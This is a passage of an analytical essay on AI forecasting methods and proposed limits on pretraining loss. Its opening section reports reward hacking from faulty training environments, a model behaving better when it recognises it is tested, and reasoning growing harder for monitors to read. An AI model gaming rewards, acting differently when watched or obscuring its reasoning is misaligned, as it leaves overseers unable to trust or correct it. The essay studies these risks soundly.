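Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to train smaller, cheaper base models much harder with reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token prediction into that later stage. He thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of environments in which models earn rewards, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

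Kaplan supports the argument with an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. On the audit's scale, where a higher score means more misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest base model, scored 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere.

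Even taken at face value, the audit compares stronger and weaker base models, not different amounts of reinforcement learning. It is evidence that a better base model may be easier to align, but it doesn't show how much worse a small model would become if a company tried to make up for its size with much more intensive training.

Lower pretraining loss could also make models harder to monitor. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan acknowledges the problem and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. He replies that better pretraining would also improve the models that do the monitoring, and he judges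 that limiting pretraining alone would be more dangerous. Nobody has compared the size of the two effects on monitoring.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with three other measures: general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Under this proposal, independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait a set number of days before using a new model to develop its successors. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss alone if a reasonable third party enforced it. They think even an incomplete limit would gain time, and that companies could tighten it later. A general capability index would at least rank o3 above GPT-4.5, but someone would still have to decide what score is too high.

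## When a mapping is evidence and when it only looks like it

Forecasts, laws and limits on pretraining loss all require choosing a number, but some uses still work with a much worse number than others. In the table, an upper bound is an amount that should be enough for an ability, and a lower bound is an amount below which nobody could reach it. A filter only picks out models that deserve a closer look.

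| Case | What people measured | What they assumed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's brain estimate | Speed of vision programs, size of the retina | The whole brain computes as densely as the retina | Central guess |
| Parameters and synapses | Number of synapses | One parameter does the work of one synapse | Central guess |
| Biological Anchors | Scaling laws, price of compute | Training compute resembles some biological quantity | Central guess for Cotra, bounds for Karnofsky |
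| Direct Approach | Prediction error of language models | Text that passes as human shows competence | Upper bound, which Epoch AI lowered to get a central guess |
| School ages | Training compute of three GPT models | Equal steps in compute bring equal steps in ability | Central guess |
| *AI 2027* time horizons | Length of tasks that models complete | The horizon at which a superhuman coder appears | Central guess |
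| EU, California and New York laws | Training compute | Models with more compute need scrutiny more often | Filter |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training compute | Nobody can build superintelligence under the cap with existing methods | Lower bound |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Pretraining loss | Lower loss brings more dangerous abilities | Lower bound, as in the treaty |

A filter can tolerate the most error in its mapping. It helps if models above the threshold are more likely to need attention than models below it, and regulators can correct some of its mistakes by testing the models it catches. It can still miss important models, such as Anthropic's frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP. An upper bound holds only if at least one method reaches the ability with the stated amount. If any method works with less than a lower bound, including a method nobody has invented yet, that bound is wrong. A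 central guess must be neither much too high nor much too low.

People sometimes use a number for a purpose it wasn't meant for. Cotra argued that once developers could afford a particular route to transformative AI, somebody would plausibly get there by that route or a cheaper one, which makes her date an upper bound. But Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, quotes a passage in which she decides to read it as "a rough central estimate". She thought other considerations pushed the date later and roughly cancelled the difference, and she admitted to weighing them all in her head. Her evidence about training costs bears on the upper bound, but the central estimate also depends on that weighing, which nobody else can check.

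### How a guessed threshold spreads the date

If a forecaster is unsure of the threshold, the resulting spread in the date is:

years of spread = orders of magnitude of uncertainty / log(yearly growth factor)

Ten orders of magnitude is a reasonable range of uncertainty for the threshold, because Cotra's median estimates for the short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by that much. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the projected date.

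| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Spread in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Doubling every 18 months, as in Moravec's slower case | 50 years |
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 25 years |
| 3.6-fold | The forecast for effective compute that Alexander cites | 18 years |
| 10.7-fold | The measured growth that he compares it with | 10 years |

A more accurate growth trend would hardly narrow the forecast date. Suppose the central threshold is eight orders of magnitude away and effective compute grows between 8-fold and 14-fold a year. Uncertainty about growth then spreads the date over 1.9 years, and uncertainty about the threshold spreads it over about 9.7. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 9.9 years, so knowing the growth rate perfectly would narrow the spread by only about two months.

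That is true only if the forecaster already knows the growth rate fairly well, and Cotra didn't. For a threshold eleven orders of magnitude away, the difference between 2.5-fold and 10.7-fold growth a year changes the forecast date by 17 years. Critics who concentrated on her anchors chose the least certain input, but a badly estimated growth rate can make the forecast just as wrong.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes further and argues that the differences between the anchors matter little compared with algorithmic progress, which compounds every year. This is partly right at today's pace. Cotra's medians for short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, a gap that 10.7-fold annual growth covers in under seven years and 2.5-fold growth covers in nearly 18. The choice of anchor matters less than it did because compute is growing faster, which required no new knowledge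 about the brain or what AI needs.

### What would count as evidence

An observation supports a mapping if it is more likely when the mapping is true than when it is false. In terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to one, the observation should barely change our confidence in the mapping, however accurate the measurement was.

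Estimates of asteroid risk are a well-supported forecast of this kind, since they also combine an extrapolated trend with a threshold. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Both steps concern a purely physical system. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumption that AI needs about as much computation as a brain "far more tenuous".

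*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls the risk in the asteroid case "point-identified", a term from econometrics. With enough data, people who started with different opinions end up close to the same value. More records of training runs can bring people closer to agreement on the growth of compute, but not on the threshold, because chip sales would look much the same whether human-level AI needed 10³⁰ FLOP or 10⁴⁰. A training run that doesn't produce human-level AI can at most count against the thresholds it has passed.

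Anchors that a forecaster picks because they sound plausible do badly on this test. A brain would still perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if machines needed a million times more training compute than Cotra thought, or a million times less. We therefore learn nothing about the mapping by measuring the brain more accurately, unless we have an independent reason to connect brain compute to training compute. The existence of a rough argument for a particular date is also weak evidence. Somebody can produce one for almost any decade, so an argument for the 2050s is only slightly more likely to exist if the 2050s are correct.

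Cotra relied partly on the idea that human designs fall short of nature's by a similar factor in different fields. Somebody could test this by choosing the measures of performance in advance, comparing many more machines with their natural counterparts, and repeating the comparison with machines from 1950 and 2000. If the gap at each date were similar across unrelated fields, that would be real evidence for extending it to brains, but the brain's computation would be a poor guide if the gap varied by many orders of magnitude.

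Fast growth in effective compute makes the arrival date of human-level AI easier to forecast but weaker evidence about which threshold was right, because different thresholds then predict closer dates. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, Cotra's short-horizon anchor predicts 2027 and her long-horizon anchor predicts 2034. If other errors are normally distributed and give each date a standard deviation of four years, an arrival in 2030 would favour the short-horizon anchor by only 1.24 to 1. At 2.5-fold growth, the two anchors predict roughly 2039 and 2056. An arrival in 2040 would then favour the short-horizon anchor by more than 1,000 to 1, or by about 7 to 1 if we doubled the standard deviation to allow for the longer wait.

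Predictions about the period before the crossing are more useful. The lifetime anchor implied one, which failed when training runs passed its threshold without transforming the economy. GPT-4o and o3 have unequal abilities at equal loss, which counts against any mapping that predicts capability from loss alone. Pachocki's forecast for a loss between 0.68 and 0.7 could soon be tested in a similar way, but only if he says which capabilities he means and what he expects to see if he is wrong.

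### Averaging the anchors

Cotra handled her uncertainty about the anchors by taking a weighted average of their distributions. David Roodman, who reviewed her draft in April 2020, objected that the anchors contradict one another. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022) quotes his argument that the anchors are all supposed to measure the same thing, so she should multiply their distributions together, which gives most weight to values that are plausible under every anchor.

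Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses, so if short horizons are right, long horizons are wrong, and there is no reason to look for a value that suits both. Another commenter pointed out that the relevant number would be the smallest threshold if AI could arrive by any of several routes, and the largest if it had to meet every threshold.

These are large differences. The table combines two hypothetical anchors with medians of 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

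| What the two anchors are | Method | Median FLOP | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses, equally likely | Average the distributions | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁹ |
| Two measurements of one quantity | Multiply the distributions | 3 × 10³⁴ | 5 × 10³² to 2 × 10³⁶ |
| Two routes, either of which is enough | Take the smaller value | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10³³ |
| Two requirements, both necessary | Take the larger value | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10³⁵ to 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

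The commenters are right that multiplying would be the wrong method for Cotra's anchors, because it gives a confident answer in a region that has low probability under both anchors. But treating the anchors as competing hypotheses makes the whole argument depend on their weights. In ordinary Bayesian averaging, each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the data. Only the lifetime anchor has been tested much, so the other weights are still close to what Cotra chose in 2020.

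Roodman said he was less interested in a mechanical formula than in getting forecasters to ask how such different frameworks could be reconciled. He ended up preferring a single model with two levels of training. The inner level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal's learning during its life. The outer level is the search for a good design, which researchers carry out for AI and evolution carried out for animals. A model like this makes a definite claim about how the two levels relate, which researchers can check.

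Averages can also seem more reliable than they are. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the estimates barely change if only the most plausible anchor in the middle is kept. The estimates would be just as stable if the middle anchor were badly wrong. Adding one absurdly low anchor and one absurdly high one, with equal weights, wouldn't change the median either. The essay acknowledges that the average may have come out well by luck, and concludes that it is "still hard to tell".

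### When algorithms can take the blame

A threshold in effective compute is harder to refute than one in raw compute, because effective compute can't be calculated from chip records alone. It also depends on how much algorithms have improved, and estimates of that differ enormously. The table converts Grok 4's 2025 training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into the compute that 2020 algorithms would have needed for the same result, assuming five years of progress at various rates.

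| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Equivalent FLOP in 2020 | Cotra's medians already passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5 × 10²⁶ | None |
| 3-fold | Several estimates | 10²⁹ | Lifetime |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime |
| 16-fold | Low end of MIRI's catch-up range | 5 × 10³² | Lifetime, short horizon |
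| 60-fold | High end of MIRI's catch-up range | 4 × 10³⁵ | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

MIRI's rates come only from 2023 to 2025, so they probably shouldn't be applied to all five years. But a forecaster who believed in the short-horizon anchor could use them to defend it whatever happened. She could use a threefold rate to say that developers hadn't reached the threshold yet if nothing transformative happened, or a sixteenfold rate to say that they had if something did.

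The explanation for Cotra's early miss is a legitimate correction, not an excuse of this kind, because Epoch AI measured algorithmic progress separately, for its own reasons, and found it much faster than she had assumed. But the correction leaves the anchors untested, since it would have brought the date forward whatever threshold she had chosen. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also says that the anchors "match nicely" with how far AI has come and how far it feels like it still has to go. But the anchors were supposed to estimate the remaining distance, and a feeling about that distance isn't an independent measurement of it.

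A commenter under *Draft report on AI timelines* praised the framework for this kind of flexibility, because someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could still use it by setting the compute requirement very high and lowering it as developers collected data. The commenter argued that everybody's forecast should be a variation on Cotra's model. This is a good argument for using the model as a shared framework that lets people see exactly where they disagree. But because the framework can fit any bottleneck, events can only test the particular numbers someone enters, not the framework itself.

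Forecasters could reduce the problem by fixing the measure of efficiency in advance. They would specify which older method to compare with newer ones, and the task and model size to use. But if the methods of 2020 could never produce human-level AI at any scale, no amount of 2020 compute corresponds to it.

### A forecast that needs more compute than evolution

We can sometimes reject a mapping before anyone builds human-level AI by working out what else it implies. The economist Robin Hanson, who had commented on Moravec's paper, asked AI researchers he knew how much of the distance to human-level ability their fields had covered in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% and reported no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and a later calculation from his informal survey gave 372.

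Hanson's method doesn't explicitly include compute, but computing power for AI research had grown about 1,000-fold in the 20 years his respondents were judging, so "progress as usual" includes growth of that kind. If the price of compute keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and spending grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year, then over 372 years cheaper compute would add 48 orders of magnitude to the largest training run, and higher spending would add more than five. Starting from GPT-3, the largest run would then exceed 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

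That is 35 orders of magnitude more than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. It is also far beyond what physics allows on Earth. By Landauer's principle, the energy from all the sunlight reaching the planet in a billion years would be enough to erase only about 2 × 10⁵⁴ bits.

So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Compute may never have been the main obstacle, in which case the forecast could still hold, but Hanson would need to explain what, other than faster machines, would set the pace of progress for centuries. The more likely mistake is to assume that feeling 5% of the way there means a twentieth of the required effort is done. One dollar invested at 10% a year takes 217 years to reach a billion dollars and only 24 more to reach ten billion. An investor who waited for the first billion, called it 10% of the goal and extrapolated in a straight line would expect to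 wait 2,174 years in all.

Evolution also suggests that the fraction of a threshold reached is a poor measure of how close a system is to human-level intelligence. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce people, but few researchers would say a chimpanzee-level AI was 99% of the way to human level.

The result also depends heavily on who answers the survey. A larger survey in 2016 gave 36 years by the same method, and two-thirds of its respondents said progress was accelerating. The answers of respondents with at least 20 years in their field implied 142 years. On the same assumptions about prices and spending, 142 years still corresponds to more than 10⁴³ FLOP, which is above the evolution anchor.

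This check can rule out only very high thresholds, and it isn't conclusive, since the evolution estimate might be too low if our ancestors were lucky. Past training runs count against very low thresholds. Together, the check and the training runs leave a range from about 10²⁹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms and assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year. At 10.7-fold growth a year, crossing that range would still take nearly twelve years.

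### Why the forecasts look more rigorous than they are

Narayanan and Kapoor call it "pseudo-quantification" when speculation is turned into numbers that people then trust because they are numbers. We are used to probabilities that come from a tested method, so we tend to take a figure more seriously than the same opinion in words. They mainly criticize estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but compute forecasts are open to the same criticism.

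A guess can look rigorous partly because it is presented alongside solid data. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal and specific forecast dates as a weak one, though their ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate. A chart that extends the compute trend to a threshold shows both signals at once. The past training runs are real data points with small errors, and it is easy to forget that someone chose where to draw the threshold line.

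Wide distributions can also mislead by looking more cautious than they are. Cotra's covers 22 orders of magnitude, but that range reflects only uncertainty about how much compute is necessary, not about whether compute is the right thing to count. Cotra herself said that the model estimates when enough compute will be attainable, not when transformative AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

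Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by some year, and a forecaster thinks it 60% likely that the model is basically sound. Her overall probability then depends on the chance she would assign if the model were not sound. It is 38% if that chance is 20%, and 62% if it is 80%. The model provides no evidence about which of those two figures she should use.

Jennifer Lin raised a version of this problem in *A review of the Bio-Anchors report* (2022). She asked how much "special sauce" a brain has, meaning whatever makes it intelligent besides the amount of computing. She wrote that as long as people can choose their own answer, uncertainty about it may dominate the discussion, and someone who thinks the answer is "a lot" may not be persuaded by the calculation.

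Caveats also get lost as other people repeat a result. Cotra asked readers not to post her key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the numbers might contain errors and didn't represent her employer's view. More than a hundred later posts and comments on two forums link to her draft report. Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra called the report informal, but it ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky thought its length and many alternative calculations would add to its authority, regardless of the uncertainty she expressed.

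Cotra could probably have done little more, short of not publishing. A comment quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) makes the same point about the *AI 2027* forecasters, who explained the limits of their approach at length and found that many readers ignored this.

Forecasts can help produce the trends they extrapolate. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to keep. An optimistic AI forecast may attract investment that pays for larger training runs, and those runs then continue the forecast trend. When that happens, the trend's continuation is not evidence that the threshold at the end of it is correct.

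### The case for explicit models

The best argument for publishing a weak estimate is that other people can correct it. Cotra entered algorithmic progress as a separate number, so when better measurements became available, Crox and others could replace it and see what changed. Nobody can revise a feeling that AI is a long way off in this way. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) makes the related argument that stated probabilities let us track who is usually right. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that they can be used alongside scenarios and other planning methods.

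Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record would help in judging forecasts of extinction. They imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. By one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the rival is worse. This is a strong objection to estimates of very rare events. It doesn't apply to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, which often give substantial probabilities to particular decades, but a track record is hard to build for those because the event happens only once.

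Unaided judgement hasn't done better so far. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those in past failed predictions. They also report that Metaculus's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was about 2070 in 2020 and had moved to about 2033 by early 2026. The median from Cotra's model in 2020 was 2052. The two forecasts had different targets, and Metaculus's later date looks worse because its bar was lower than the one many definitions set. If AI meets both targets around 2030, Cotra's model will have been wrong by about 20 years and the crowd by about 40.

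That supports doing the calculation, but it is little evidence for the anchors, since much of the benefit may have come from noticing how fast compute was growing. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that the model gives no positive reason to change your mind if you already expect AI soon on other grounds. He valued it mainly as an answer to people who thought transformative AI was nowhere close.

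He also defended its use as a bound, which needs much less accuracy. Yudkowsky replied that even an upper bound assumes the method works. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work with enough compute and several decades of new ideas.

This disagreement passes the likelihood test, because the two views predicted different things. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen considerably since GPT-4, which we would expect if methods descended from GPT kept improving with scale, but not if they had saturated. This favours Karnofsky, although OpenAI has also changed its methods considerably, so Yudkowsky's claim about the exact design may still be true. The lower loss is evidence that these methods continue to improve with scale, but it doesn't support any particular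 threshold.

Turning even a bound into a probability takes judgement. Karnofsky wrote that he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate as a 60% to 65% chance that it would. He lowered this to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor would call the result a feeling dressed up as a number, and they would be right. But because Karnofsky explained his reasoning, a reader who rejects the burden of proof can add back the 10 to 15 points.

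An error in the threshold or the growth rate can bring the forecast date forward as easily as push it back, so an unreliable date is no reason to relax. People who dismiss these forecasts often assume it is, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Correcting Cotra's errors brought the date forward. Her model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. The uncertainty isn't always symmetrical, however. If the central threshold is only three orders of magnitude away and growth is 10.7-fold a year, a forecast can be at most about three years too late, but it can be too early by much more.

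Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public, particularly for a burdensome policy such as restricting open models. They don't object to private or academic forecasting. I think that is the right standard for a ban that depends on one particular threshold, but it is less obviously right for precautions that impose little burden, which may be worth taking across a wide range of possible arrival dates for advanced AI.

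### Questions to ask about a forecast

These questions apply to any forecast that extends a trend in compute, data, parameters or loss to a named level of AI:

1. Which numbers did somebody measure, and which did somebody choose? If the forecaster chose the threshold, it helps to know what other values she considered and whether she already had a date in mind.

2. Is the threshold an upper bound, a lower bound, a central guess or a filter? If it started as one and became another, what justified the change?

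3. How far does the date move if the threshold is 1,000 times higher or lower? At 3.6-fold growth the answer is 5.4 years each way, and at 10.7-fold growth it is 2.9. The less it moves, the less a correct date will say about the threshold.

4. What should we see before the crossing if the mapping is right, and what should we see if it is wrong? "Better models" isn't enough, since almost everybody expects those.

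5. How will anyone know that developers have reached the threshold? For effective compute, the forecaster should name the measure of efficiency before the result is in.

6. Does the mapping give sensible answers elsewhere? One can try it on older models, on narrow tasks such as chess, or on the total computation of evolution.

7. What does the forecaster believe if the whole framework is wrong? She needn't squeeze this into a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers use other ways of expressing uncertainty as well. A separate date for each mapping, with the reasons for and against it, would often be more useful than one average.
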